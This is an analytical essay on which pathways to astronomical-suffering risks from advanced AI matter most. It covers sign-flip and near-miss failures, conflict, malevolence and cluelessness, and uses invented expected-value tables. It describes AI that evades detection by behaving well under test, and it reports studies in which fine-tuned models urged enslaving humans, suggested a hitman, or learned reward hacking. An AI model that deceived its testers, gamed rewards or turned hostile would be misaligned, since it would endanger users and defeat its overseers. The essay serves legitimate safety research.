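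Yudkowsky prefers never to give an early AI a full description of human values, and above all to leave out whatever identifies outcomes worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. People labeling examples for it would mark death and everything worse than death alike as "bad". With its goals reversed, the AI might still kill everyone, but it wouldn't single out torture, because it would lack the information to tell torture from death.

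He doesn't think the same strategy can work against extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Far fewer possible AIs would cause outcomes worse than extinction. Most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill us, and only an AI that specifically identifies the worst outcomes would bring them about. Developers can therefore stay well away from building one.

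Readers on Arbital, the reference site where the proposal appeared, raised two objections. The first is that an AI that puts death and fates worse than death under one label would treat them as equivalent. If it had to choose between extinction and something worse, it might choose the worse outcome, and it would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The second is that people's values are mostly comparisons. To learn that someone values being free of pain, an AI has to compare that state with being in pain, so it seems to learn what people hate along with what they want.

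The second objection has become stronger since 2017. Language models learn from human writing, including descriptions of torture, so they already have the information Yudkowsky wanted to leave out. Developers could still try to keep it out of a model's goals by not rewarding the model for ranking terrible outcomes against one another, but that would give less protection than he had in mind.

Gloor suggests other safety nets. One is a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. But developers would have to agree on the checks and make sure the backup took over at the right time. Another is to test early systems only on harmless goals, so that if one unexpectedly became superintelligent, the result would be comparatively mild.

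### Would anyone notice in time?

A reversed goal is about as obvious an error as a developer can make, and many people expect that someone would catch it during training. In the online discussion of such bugs, the participant who gave the probability of under one in a million argued that developers would see the AI doing the opposite of what they wanted and turn it off, as OpenAI did. The participant also argued that an AI would need time to learn how to deceive developers, and that they would notice the error well before then. In this participant's experience, the most likely result of a reversed goal is that the AI learns nothing.

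This argument is convincing for an AI that starts from nothing, but GPT-2 could already write when the reward training began, which is why the reversed reward produced fluent text. Developers still teach language models a great deal about the world before they reward particular behaviour, so a reversed reward could now affect a system that is already very capable. Even then, the model would change in many small steps, and developers would have a chance to notice this in its output. A sign error would be more alarming if someone inserted a literal description of human values into a finished, capable AI. The same participant thought such an error could be disastrous but seriously doubted that anyone will build AI that way.

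The usual reply is that the error could come after deployment. Suppose an AI keeps learning while people use it. A programmer changes the meaning of a database setting but forgets to update one of the programs that read it, and the AI starts working against its own target. Checks during training couldn't have caught this, because the error didn't exist yet. By the time it appeared, the system might also be capable enough to act before anyone reacted, or to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

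The reply shows that training checks are not enough, but not that the catastrophe is likely. For it to happen, the AI would have to take its goals from something that a small change can reverse, and its operators would have to miss a complete reversal of its behaviour, which is far more conspicuous than most bugs.

MisconfiguredMinds is less vulnerable to this objection. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness would do nearly what its designers wanted, so they might discover the mistake only after it had created a great many minds, or never. But an AI that did the opposite of what its designers wanted, which is the near miss people would notice most easily, would produce a much higher density of suffering.

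### Near misses compared with other failures

Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall than the alternatives. His curve shows only the risk of near misses, and he warns that an AI fully aligned with human values or one that makes paperclips could also cause astronomical suffering.

He gives two reasons why near-miss systems might do less harm than it first seems. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds may understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if the results were useful. Many near-miss systems might also misunderstand what a mind is, and so create far fewer minds that can feel than a fully aligned AI would.

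Tomasik weighs this against SignFlip and more realistic failures that resemble it. These could be so devastating that, even at a very low probability, they would make near misses the most dangerous kind of failure. He writes that he doesn't know enough about the subject to have a firm opinion on whether they would.

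## The case against ranking the pathways

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to know which pathway is most dangerous before deciding what to work on. Baumann gives three reasons to be wary of focusing on particular scenarios.

One problem with ranking the pathways is availability bias, the tendency to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. Two superintelligences threatening each other is a memorable scenario, and people who spend years studying it may come to think it more likely than it is. Baumann thinks s-risks could plausibly come from a broad range of sources, so he sketches many scenarios and explores none in depth.

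Another reason is the lack of feedback, since someone who put the wrong pathway first might never find out. Baumann's remaining reason is that people may have thought of only a few of the possibilities, much as scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. All the scenarios in his typology might together make up only a small fraction of s-risks.

Unknown s-risks are a bigger problem for a ranking of detailed scenarios than for a ranking of pathways. Baumann expects that some will fit his existing classes, for example because future agents have unanticipated reasons to cause harm. But they could still change the order of the pathways. Suppose researchers can trace 4 units of expected suffering to conflict and 2 to incidental causes, and scenarios that nobody has imagined account for another 60. If 32 of those 60 units come from incidental causes and 28 from conflict,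 the totals are 34 for incidental causes and 32 for conflict, which reverses the order based on known scenarios alone.

### Working on risk factors

As an alternative to ranking the pathways, Baumann proposes finding and addressing conditions that make many s-risks more likely or more severe, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019). Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, repeats Baumann's comparison with medicine, that a doctor can recommend exercise and a better diet without knowing which disease the patient would otherwise get.

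All four pathways depend on advanced technology, since astronomical suffering is arguably impossible without it. Baumann doesn't regard technology as bad in itself, and he points out that s-risks depend mainly on what happens once every possible invention exists. The order of inventions therefore matters less for s-risks than for extinction, which a single dangerous invention at the wrong moment could cause.

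The next factor is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. Baumann thinks people could, in principle, avert most of them if they had the will. They might not try because they don't know about the danger, are racing against competitors, or don't care. Ignorance matters most where precautions have to come early. For example, designers would need to build surrogate goals into an AI before a conflict starts. Racing encourages developers to neglect safety, which could lead to near misses, and it can also turn into open conflict. Indifference contributes to incidental suffering, especially when the victims are animals or digital minds. Yet Baumann is unsure whether greater concern would reduce agential s-risks, and thinks it might increase them.

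Weak security and law enforcement contribute most directly to harm from malevolence, because some people will probably always want to hurt others. They also contribute to conflict if nobody can stop an AI system from making threats. Baumann suspects that, for s-risks, strong defences may be a bigger danger than strong weapons, which people usually worry about because they make it tempting to strike first. If the distances between galaxies made invasion impossible, nobody could deter a cruel ruler from tormenting the minds in his own territory. An indifferent civilisation that relied on suffering workers would be just as safe from outside pressure, so a lack of enforcement can contribute to incidental suffering too.

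Polarisation and diverging values make compromise harder. Groups that can't bargain may fail to agree even on small sacrifices to avoid incidental suffering, and their disputes are more likely to escalate into conflict. When values differ widely, some group is also more likely to act malevolently, out of hatred, sadism or a wish for revenge. These divisions are less closely linked to near misses, and would contribute to them mostly through rivalry between developers.

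Baumann worries most about combinations of factors. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because good conditions in one area can make up for bad ones in another. If few people cared about suffering but political institutions took everyone's concerns into account, those few might achieve a lot. Rules against deliberate harm and threats might also prevent the worst outcomes in a polarised world.

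The simplest model with this property multiplies the factors:

risk = technology × lack of effort × weak security × polarisation.

Suppose each factor has a value of 1 in good conditions and 3 in bad ones. One bad factor triples the risk, while four multiply it by 81. In this model, cutting any factor by a third cuts the total risk by a third, whichever pathway would have led to the suffering. Baumann gives no formula, and real factors may not combine so neatly. Ajantaival similarly concludes from the idea of compounding risks that it is better to keep every factor at a fairly safe level than to try to eliminate any single one.

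The approach works well when a factor makes every pathway worse, but some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Surveillance might catch a sadist secretly running simulations of torture, but it might also help a malevolent government stay in power forever. Anyone deciding whether to expand it has to judge which danger is greater, which means comparing scenarios again. Someone with a limited budget also has to decide which risk factor to work on. Ajantaival acknowledges that researchers have reached no clear consensus on the most promising aims.

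### Cluelessness

A more fundamental objection applies to both risk factors and pathways. Philosophers call people clueless when they can't tell whether an action would make the world better or worse overall, usually because its effects on the far future are hard to judge. If work on AI conflict might raise or lower the amount of future suffering, and nobody can tell which, it doesn't help to know that conflict is the largest pathway. Suppose a project could reduce or increase the suffering from its pathway by up to 1%. On a pathway ten times as large, both the possible benefit and the possible harm would be ten times as large.

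*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea with imprecise probabilities. It argues that when evidence is very poor, any exact probability is arbitrary, so a person should use a set of probabilities instead. One action is better than another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the set and better on at least one. If it does better on some and worse on others, the person is clueless about which action is better.

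Their main example, adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, is a choice between two charities. One provides nets that protect children from malaria, and the other grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 units to a child whose life they save, and a wish is worth 1. But saving lives might increase the population and use up natural resources. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere between 30% and 80% if the donor pays for nets. The expected values are:

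- wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- nets, at 30%: 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15
- nets, at 80%: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

The nets could be better or much worse than the wish, so the donor is clueless and may choose either. Most people would still say the donor should buy the nets.

### Two forms of bracketing

Kollin and colleagues defend this intuition with a rule they call bracketing, which sets aside the consequences that leave a person clueless. In the bottom-up form, the donor considers each beneficiary separately and ignores those for whom neither option is clearly at least as good as the other. This excludes future generations but not the two children. A gain of 10 for one child outweighs a gain of 1 for the other, so the donor should buy the nets.

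However, the bottom-up form can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose a coin of completely unknown bias is about to be tossed. Option A gives Ann 1 unit for certain, plus 10 to Ben on heads or 10 to Cal on tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to Cal on heads or 20 to Ben on tails. Nobody can tell which option is better for Ben or for Cal, so the rule excludes both and selects A because it is better for Ann. Yet B produces a total of 20 however the coin lands, compared with 11 for A.

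The top-down form avoids this mistake, and Kollin and colleagues prefer it. It uses the largest groups of beneficiaries whose combined welfare can be compared. In the coin example, that group is all three people, so the rule selects B. In the charity example, it is the two children, so the rule still selects the nets. If there are several such groups and they favour different options, the rule gives no verdict.

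Both forms can also rank options in a circle, with B above A, C above B and A above C. Someone who followed such a ranking step by step might end up with something worse than they started with. The paper describes a version for sequences of choices that prevents this, although its authors aren't confident it is the best one.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes because people are generally more clueless about the far future than the near future. A donor can often predict what malaria nets will do for children now, but can't tell whether the donation will help or harm people in a million years, so bracketing sets the distant effects aside. Applied to s-risks, it would set aside astronomical suffering from all four pathways, and we would have to justify work on any of them by its more predictable benefits.

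The effects of near-term work aren't always predictable either. *What to do about near term cluelessness in animal welfare* gives the example of a charity that promotes electrical stunning to make the slaughter of fish more humane. It warns that a project that looks very cost-effective on a best guess may be no better than doing nothing.

Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, who wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* with one other co-author, have also published work on conflict between AI systems, according to the list in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*. The list describes safe Pareto improvements as an "unusually robust approach" to preventing catastrophic conflict. But these improvements guarantee a benefit only to the bargaining agents, not to others the bargain might affect, so they can't by themselves answer the objection from cluelessness.

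### Targeted work and lock-in

People who want to improve the far future can work broadly, for example by promoting concern for suffering or more stable political institutions, or they can target something specific, such as an AI design less prone to destructive conflict. DiGiovanni suggests in his guide that targeted work may be less likely to backfire, because it avoids unintended changes to many other things. Broad work could improve a wider range of futures, including ones nobody has foreseen, which is an advantage if most s-risks are unknown.

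In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni separates two questions to answer when checking whether an intervention could backfire. Outcome robustness concerns whether the intended change would be good. Space colonisation by humans may sound better than colonisation by a misaligned AI, but the two could differ in so many ways that it is unclear which would be better. Implementation robustness concerns whether the work would bring about the intended change without harmful side effects. AI safety work might make companies complacent, for example, or prevent an AI takeover only for humanity to die in a war between great powers.

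Targeted work mostly helps with implementation, because there are fewer side effects to check, but the target may still be a bad one. For example, a project could reliably make AI commitments more credible and still do harm by encouraging threats, as Clifton warned.

Some near-term events might also have lasting effects. DiGiovanni's guide uses the term "persistent states" for conditions that the world would not leave for a very long time, if ever. The first AI able to defeat its rivals and protect its goals from change could create one. If some persistent states are more likely than others to lead to s-risks, researchers need only predict which near-term actions make the dangerous ones less likely, without tracing the effects of those actions through millions of years. DiGiovanni concedes that it may be very hard to tell which states are dangerous.

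Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni himself, later argued more pessimistically that even if people know which permanent outcomes are bad, they may not know which actions prevent them. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens could help someone build a biological weapon, and warnings about catastrophic risks could give bad actors ideas. People must also allow for causes they haven't thought of, and there is no principled way to assign these a probability.

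These examples show that well-meant work can backfire, but not that it is as likely to do harm as good. The disagreement is over how wide a range of probabilities a reasonable person should consider. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill don't think any reasonable range allows for work on AI risk saving as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. If they are right, the argument from lock-in fails for many actions, though perhaps not for those whose effects are unusually direct and easy to check.

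Magnus Vinding gives a different reply. In Ajantaival's summary, he argues that people often find good strategies in games, business and politics even though they can't predict how events will turn out. The comparison is helpful, but chess players have learned from a great many finished games, while s-risk researchers have no past outcomes to learn from, which is the lack of feedback that worried Baumann.

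Choosing a project does not always imply a ranking, which partly answers the more practical objection that anyone who chooses has already ranked the options. If neither of two projects is better, a researcher may choose one, perhaps because it suits their skills, without implying that it does more good. But an organisation that chooses a project because it expects the project to prevent more suffering is relying on a ranking, even if it never publishes one. It would do better to state its reasons so that others can criticise them.

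### CLR's "strategic readiness"

CLR has tried to prepare for action without assuming that every promising project is safe. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) describe a "strategic readiness" programme to work out when and how an intervention would robustly reduce s-risks. Its methods included scenario planning and "nearcasting", which means forecasting on the assumption that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's. Researchers would also model the effects of possible interventions to identify the conditions in which to act.

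CLR intended to spend most of its research effort on experiments with language models rather than on strategic readiness. The experiments might cover model personas, negotiations between several AI systems, and AI assistants for strategic research. They were meant partly to help CLR gain expertise and build relationships with AI companies and other safety researchers. Those skills and contacts could be useful later, even if nobody yet knows which intervention to support. The experiments would also show how present models behave, but not whether the work reduces s-risks.

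The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports that CLR developed ways to judge when and how to intervene, but that much of this research remains private. Outsiders therefore can't fully assess how well it answers the objection from cluelessness. For 2026, CLR planned to study how its own projects might backfire and to watch for developments that would show it was safe to go ahead. By then it had narrowed its main research to malicious personas and safe Pareto improvements. This choice ranks projects, at least provisionally, even though CLR sees no single path to catastrophe as particularly likely.

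## How probability and severity decide the ranking

Ranking the pathways, even provisionally, requires weighing how likely each one is and how much suffering it would cause. Two researchers can agree on how every pathway works and still rank them differently if they disagree about how likely one is or how severe it would be.

The table below gives invented figures for each pathway, with a sign flip representing near misses. Severity is a fraction of the most suffering physically possible, as in Tomasik's one-in-a-million argument. The last column is probability times severity, in millionths of that maximum.

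| Pathway | Probability | Share of the maximum | Expected suffering (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 1% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Incidental suffering | 20% | 0.0001 | 20 |
| Malevolence | 1% | 0.001 | 10 |
| Sign flip | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 |

Conflict ranks first because it would be a hundred times as severe as incidental suffering, although incidental suffering is twenty times as likely. The sign flip would be by far the most severe of the four, but it ranks last because it is so improbable.

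Raising the probability of a sign flip to one in a thousand increases its expected suffering to 1,000 millionths, ten times conflict's, and moves it from last place to first. If the sign flip's probability stays the same but the share for incidental suffering rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, incidental suffering comes first, with 200 millionths. No evidence available today could rule out either change. Smaller changes would also be enough, since incidental suffering overtakes conflict once its share passes 0.0005, and the sign flip does so once its probability passes one in 10,000.

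Using a single figure for severity is also a simplification, since every pathway could turn out relatively mild or extremely bad. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that incidental suffering, if it happens, would reach a share of 0.0001, but sees a 10% chance that it would reach 0.01. The average share is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

about eleven times the share the forecaster considers most likely. With a 20% probability of happening at all, incidental suffering now accounts for 218 millionths and comes first. So two people who both say that incidental suffering would "probably be fairly mild" may still disagree about whether it belongs at the top. It depends on how seriously they take the small chance that it wouldn't be mild.

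### What extra effort could avert

The ranking can change again when we include what extra effort would achieve. Suppose a donor has £10 million to spend on one pathway, and the money would avert the following fractions (also invented).

| Pathway | Expected suffering (millionths) | Fraction averted | Suffering averted (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Malevolence | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
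| Conflict | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Incidental suffering | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The sign flip accounts for a hundredth as much expected suffering as conflict, but the donor would do three times as much good by working on it as by working on conflict. A figure as high as 30% might be realistic if a cheap engineering check, such as having two teams write the AI's goals separately, caught many sign flips.

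But developers have their own reasons to catch an error that makes their AI do the opposite of what they want. DiGiovanni makes the related point that the parts of AI control that matter for s-risks deserve high priority only if they are hard or obscure enough that other people might not solve them anyway. If there is a 99% chance that developers would add the same check without the donor's help, the donation averts only 0.3% of the expected suffering from sign flips, or 0.003 millionths, and the sign flip ranks last.

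DiGiovanni also suggests that preventing malevolent people from causing s-risks may be easier than finding predictable ways to influence AI, whose behaviour may be much harder to model than people's. This gives some reason to assign malevolence a higher fraction than conflict. It isn't a strong one, because a dictator with advanced AI would also be hard to predict, and many people already work on limiting the power of rulers.

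The fractions apply only to the next £10 million. When a problem is neglected, the best opportunities are less likely to have been taken, so early money usually achieves more than later money. If the first £10 million averted 2% of the suffering from malevolence and the second averted only 0.5%, the second would prevent 0.05 millionths, and the donor should spend it on conflict instead. A field with enough people and money would therefore probably work on several pathways at once, even if everyone in it agreed on which was largest.

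### How moral views change the order

The example puts all suffering on one scale. On that view, an hour of agony might be as bad as a thousand hours of mild distress, in which case two thousand hours of mild distress would be worse than the hour of agony. This raises incidental suffering in the ranking, because such suffering could affect enormous populations of digital workers or simulated animals, even if most of them never felt anything extreme.

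Other views give priority to the most intense suffering. Suppose extreme suffering makes up 2% of incidental suffering, 50% of the suffering from conflict, 90% of the suffering from malevolence and all of the suffering from a sign flip. Counting only extreme suffering would then give 50 millionths for conflict, 9 for malevolence, 1 for a sign flip and 0.4 for incidental suffering. Incidental suffering would fall from second place to last.

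A much weaker priority is enough to change the order. Let w be the extra weight that a person gives to extreme suffering, so that w = 1 means no priority at all. The weighted totals for two of the pathways are:

- incidental suffering: 19.6 + 0.4w
- malevolence: 1 + 9w

Malevolence overtakes incidental suffering once w exceeds about 2.2. Most people would probably give agony at least that much extra weight, if they accept that suffering can be weighed this way.

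The result also depends on how much of the suffering is extreme, a factual question that a moral view can't settle. Incidental suffering might include vast numbers of simulated animals that starve or are eaten alive. If half of it were extreme, it would contain 10 millionths of extreme suffering and still rank above malevolence even for someone who counted only extreme suffering.

A related view, prioritarianism, holds that helping people is more valuable the worse off they are. It came up in the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), a podcast interview with Kaj Sotala, who helped develop the early account of how an indifferent superintelligence could cause suffering. Prioritarians would rather give five extra points of happiness to someone in hellish conditions than to someone who was doing well. Their view often gives priority to the victims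 of deliberate torment. But a prioritarian who judged lives as a whole might be more concerned about a digital worker in moderate pain for a thousand years than about someone who suffered agony for an hour in an otherwise good life.

Giving suffering more weight than happiness doesn't by itself change the ranking. But happiness does matter when judging which futures are worse than extinction. Sotala imagines a future with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. A classical utilitarian might accept that future, while hoping for something better. A sign flip would leave no happy galaxies to make up for the suffering, so it would be worse than extinction on nearly any view. People who care equally about happiness and suffering therefore have reason to worry more about sign flips than about by-products in a mostly happy civilisation.

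Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, draws on the ethics of risk, which asks when it is acceptable to expose others to danger, rather than multiplying probabilities by amounts of suffering. The answer depends on whether those people have consented, who makes the decision and who stands to benefit. For example, driving a badly injured person to hospital faster than usual slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. This seems right if it spares the passenger chronic pain, but wrong if it only makes someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a benefit that relieves nothing bad a "pure benefit", and thinks that risking great harm to others for one is especially hard to justify.

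He applies this to plans to settle space and fill it with happy beings. The people who would suffer if such a plan went wrong are probably not the people who would have been happy if it had gone well, because the two futures would contain different individuals. They also can't consent to the risk. On this reasoning, a near miss such as MisconfiguredMinds, which starts from an attempt to create happy minds, would be an especially objectionable risk to take, however small its probability. The same goes for a civilisation that expands to create more happiness and causes suffering as a by-product. But this reasoning is about which risks people may impose on others, not which pathway contains the most suffering, so a donor trying to reduce a danger others have created still has to know how large it is.

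Knutsson gives two reasons to worry about deliberate harm. He pays special attention to the most severe suffering, and he expects that suffering could become more intense than anything now possible, because new beings have a greater capacity for it or torture methods become more effective. Better torture methods would mostly increase the harm from malevolence and threats, but an indifferent AI could also create beings with a greater capacity to suffer.

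Knutsson also writes that conflict is perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks, and gives the example of an escalating war between global powers with potent technology. This is limited support for ranking conflict first, because he has in mind particularly the conflicts that could lead to astronomical suffering, so their importance is partly built into the description. A war between states could also lead to an s-risk by bringing a cruel ruler to power, in which case the suffering would belong under malevolence. He proposes helping current victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which might discourage later wars. That would be worth doing for the victims' sake even if conflict were a minor source of s-risks.

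### The estimates researchers have published

Researchers have published very few real estimates that could replace the invented ones, and no systematic survey has asked them to compare the four pathways. In 2023 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks*, hoping for something like the scores that 80,000 Hours had given to other problems. One person replied that there were none, "at least not public ones", and added that CLR's researchers considered conflict between AI systems the most concerning s-risk, but that it might be hard to understand all their reasons without talking to them. Another pointed out that the scale of the worst scenarios is hard to estimate because they involve such vast populations and periods of time.

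Five years earlier, Sotala had been just as cautious, saying in the Future of Life Institute interview that it was "impossible to really give any probability estimates" for s-risks from superintelligence, though he thought they had a reasonable probability. He said some people at the Foundational Research Institute, as CLR was then called, thought s-risks might be even more probable than extinction, depending on many assumptions. By contrast, DiGiovanni wrote in 2023 that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, and 80,000 Hours made a similar guess about outcomes worse than extinction.

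These statements may both be true, because they concern different outcomes. Sotala used the older, absolute definition of an s-risk. He and Gloor distinguished three kinds of outcome. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", enough suffering to meet that definition exists at some point, possibly alongside far more happiness. In a "net suffering outcome", unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point, though things might improve later. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. Someone could reasonably consider the first more likely than extinction and the last much less likely.

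Researchers have made numerical estimates for some narrower questions. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik gives a 52% probability, barely above even odds, that AI with broadly human abilities would lead to less expected suffering if humans controlled it than if they didn't. The next table lists this figure alongside estimates from earlier sections.

| Who gave it | What it refers to | Estimate |
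|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, last updated in 2019 | Space colonisation by humans or their descendants causes more suffering than it prevents | About 70% |
| Tomasik, as Vinding reports | Human control of advanced AI means less expected suffering than a lack of control | 52% |
| A participant in an online discussion | A catastrophe worse than extinction from a bug such as a sign flip | About 1 in 3,000, later 1 in 30,000 |
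| Another participant in that discussion | An AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal kills everyone before anybody notices | Under 1 in a million |

Only the estimates from the online discussion concern a single pathway, and these are individuals' guesses about slightly different events. The ranking of the sign flip in the example depends on which of them is used. At a probability of 1 in 3,000, it would account for 333 millionths and come first, but at 1 in 30,000 it would account for 33 millionths and come second.

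Nobody seems to have published a probability for astronomical suffering from conflict or from malevolence. The forecasts relevant to incidental suffering cover whether digital minds will exist, but not how likely it is that astronomical numbers of them would suffer. Tomasik's 70% doesn't require the suffering to reach any particular scale.

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares (2022) comes closer to giving probabilities for a full range of outcomes. He sorts futures into seven classes, from "Strong Utopia" to "Strong Dystopia". A "Weak Dystopia" is worse than an empty universe, and a "Strong Dystopia" is about as bad as physically possible. He estimates how likely each class is in four scenarios: humans build superintelligent AI that does what they would ideally want, humans never build superintelligent AI, aliens with superintelligent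 AI take over, or humans build misaligned superintelligent AI. He describes his numbers as very rough and unstable. He thinks building AI with anything like current methods would by default produce a universe with nothing of value in it, which would contain little suffering or happiness.

Soares's classes can't be used to rank the pathways, since they don't distinguish between causes. They also measure the overall value of a future, so a galaxy of people in agony could exist within a future he would call "Pretty Good" if enough of the other galaxies were happy. In the essay, "~0" stands for any probability above zero but below 0.5%, which hides large differences in expected suffering in the worst cases. For an outcome about as bad as physically possible, a probability of 0.4% would mean 4,000 millionths of expected suffering, forty times as much as conflict in the example, while a probability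 of one in a billion would mean 0.001 millionths.

It could be useful to survey researchers about probability and severity separately, using the same definition of an s-risk. The answers would show whether people who rank conflict first think it is more likely than others do, or expect it to be worse. Even in a careful survey, though, most answers would be guesses, and some philosophers doubt that such guesses can guide action.

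### Unlikely accidents and deliberate harm

The worst outcomes seem improbable mainly because things would have to go wrong in very specific ways. Many people will try to bring about a good future, and hardly anyone will aim for the worst one. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons for doubt: there is no direct empirical evidence of s-risks, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards other goals.

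Conflict shows how quickly the conditions add up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that several AI systems of similar power will exist, a 50% chance that at least one of them will care about suffering, a 20% chance that another will then threaten it with suffering on a vast scale, and a 10% chance that bargaining will fail and the other will carry out the threat. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

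0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or half the 1% in the example. Further conditions would reduce it more. But a long list of steps can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. The first threat may fail and a later one succeed in starting a war, and an arms race could make several of the steps more likely at once. There are also other ways for AI systems to end up in a destructive conflict.

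Incidental suffering has fewer preconditions, so it would probably come first if probability were all that mattered.

An agent trying to cause suffering could cause far more of it than one that didn't care. If it had ten times as many victims, and each suffered ten times as intensely for ten times as long, it would cause a thousand times as much suffering. Deliberate harm could then be a thousand times less likely than incidental suffering and still contribute as much to the expected total.

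DiGiovanni makes a broader argument for concentrating on the worst cases. He thinks that shifting the future from one of these cases to a typical outcome could prevent many times more suffering than shifting it from a typical outcome to one with no suffering. The observable universe probably contains very little suffering compared with what it could contain. And if no s-risk occurs, future people may deal with familiar causes of suffering, such as disease and poverty, without our help. The argument assumes that a fairly small number of factors cause a large share of expected suffering and that people today can influence them. DiGiovanni compares the alternative to mental illness, where someone who wants to help may have to choose among treatments for many different illnesses if most cases have no single root cause.

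This reasoning needs a limit, or any scenario could top the list if someone described it as bad enough. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Sotala for the Future of Life Institute, gives the example of a stranger who says that unless you give him a million dollars, he will simulate 10<sup>40</sup> suffering minds until the universe ends. Perry thinks the threat is too unlikely to take seriously. Sotala likewise thinks a risk deserves work only if it has a reasonable probability, however severe it would be.

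Because severity is measured as a share of the maximum, it can never exceed 1, so expected suffering can never exceed the probability of the outcome. To match the 100 millionths from conflict, even the worst outcome physically possible needs a probability of at least one in 10,000. Extreme severity can make up for a small probability, but not for one below that threshold, such as the chance that the stranger is telling the truth.

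The ranking therefore depends heavily on how likely a powerful agent is to want to cause suffering. In the interview, Perry suggested that a superintelligence was unlikely to cause astronomical suffering out of malevolence. Sotala agreed, and was more worried about incentives that lead agents to cause suffering while pursuing other goals. If the probability of an AI that wants suffering is one in a billion, such an AI adds at most 0.001 millionths to the total. If the probability is one in a hundred and the AI would reach only a tenth of the maximum, it adds 1,000 millionths, more than seven times as much as all four pathways in the original example combined.

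## Whether AI systems could come to want to harm

If training could make an AI system want to harm others, it could cause suffering deliberately without a cruel ruler or a dispute between rivals. Malevolence could then arise even in systems whose developers meant well, so keeping malevolent people out of power would remove only part of this risk. Conflict would also become more likely, because there are fewer deals that a spiteful agent prefers to war.

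In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This includes a general wish to harm others, a wish for revenge, and hostility towards a particular group. Spite doesn't have to involve suffering, since an agent can also frustrate others by killing them or destroying what they value. Sadism is a wish for suffering itself, so it matters more for s-risks.

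The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) moved its experimental work towards these motives in its 2026 Model Persona agenda. Its previous agenda, which Taylor describes in *Measurement Research Agenda*, focused mainly on suffering that AI systems create deliberately during conflict. That agenda already listed spite and vengefulness, but as traits that could start or escalate a conflict. The new one also considers systems that would create suffering without any conflict, and so gives more weight to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It aims to understand and steer how such traits arise, whereas the earlier work mostly tried to measure them. As recently as December 2025, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025) described CLR's research as primarily about reducing conflict.

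CLR has not reversed its 2019 ranking, which put conflict among the most important s-risks. It chose to study personas partly because no single path to catastrophe stood out and the research could be useful in many scenarios. It studies malice because a powerful malicious system could make the future much worse than an empty one. If an AI ends up misaligned, CLR would therefore rather it were indifferent to people than malicious.

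### Insecure code and unpopular tastes

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing language model further on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer from the assistant contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

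It also gave hostile answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code. One answer to a request for philosophical thoughts about AI was that AI should enslave humans. Another advised someone who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

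Betley and colleagues compared the result with three other kinds of training. One group of models learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but the user in these examples had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. None of these groups became misaligned in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical, so the flaws alone can't explain the hostility. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, since hiding a flaw from a trusting user seems malicious in a way that supplying a flawed example on request doesn't.

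Other kinds of data can have the same effect. Bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which models learned reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. The tasks were harmless, but the models' misbehaviour spread beyond them.

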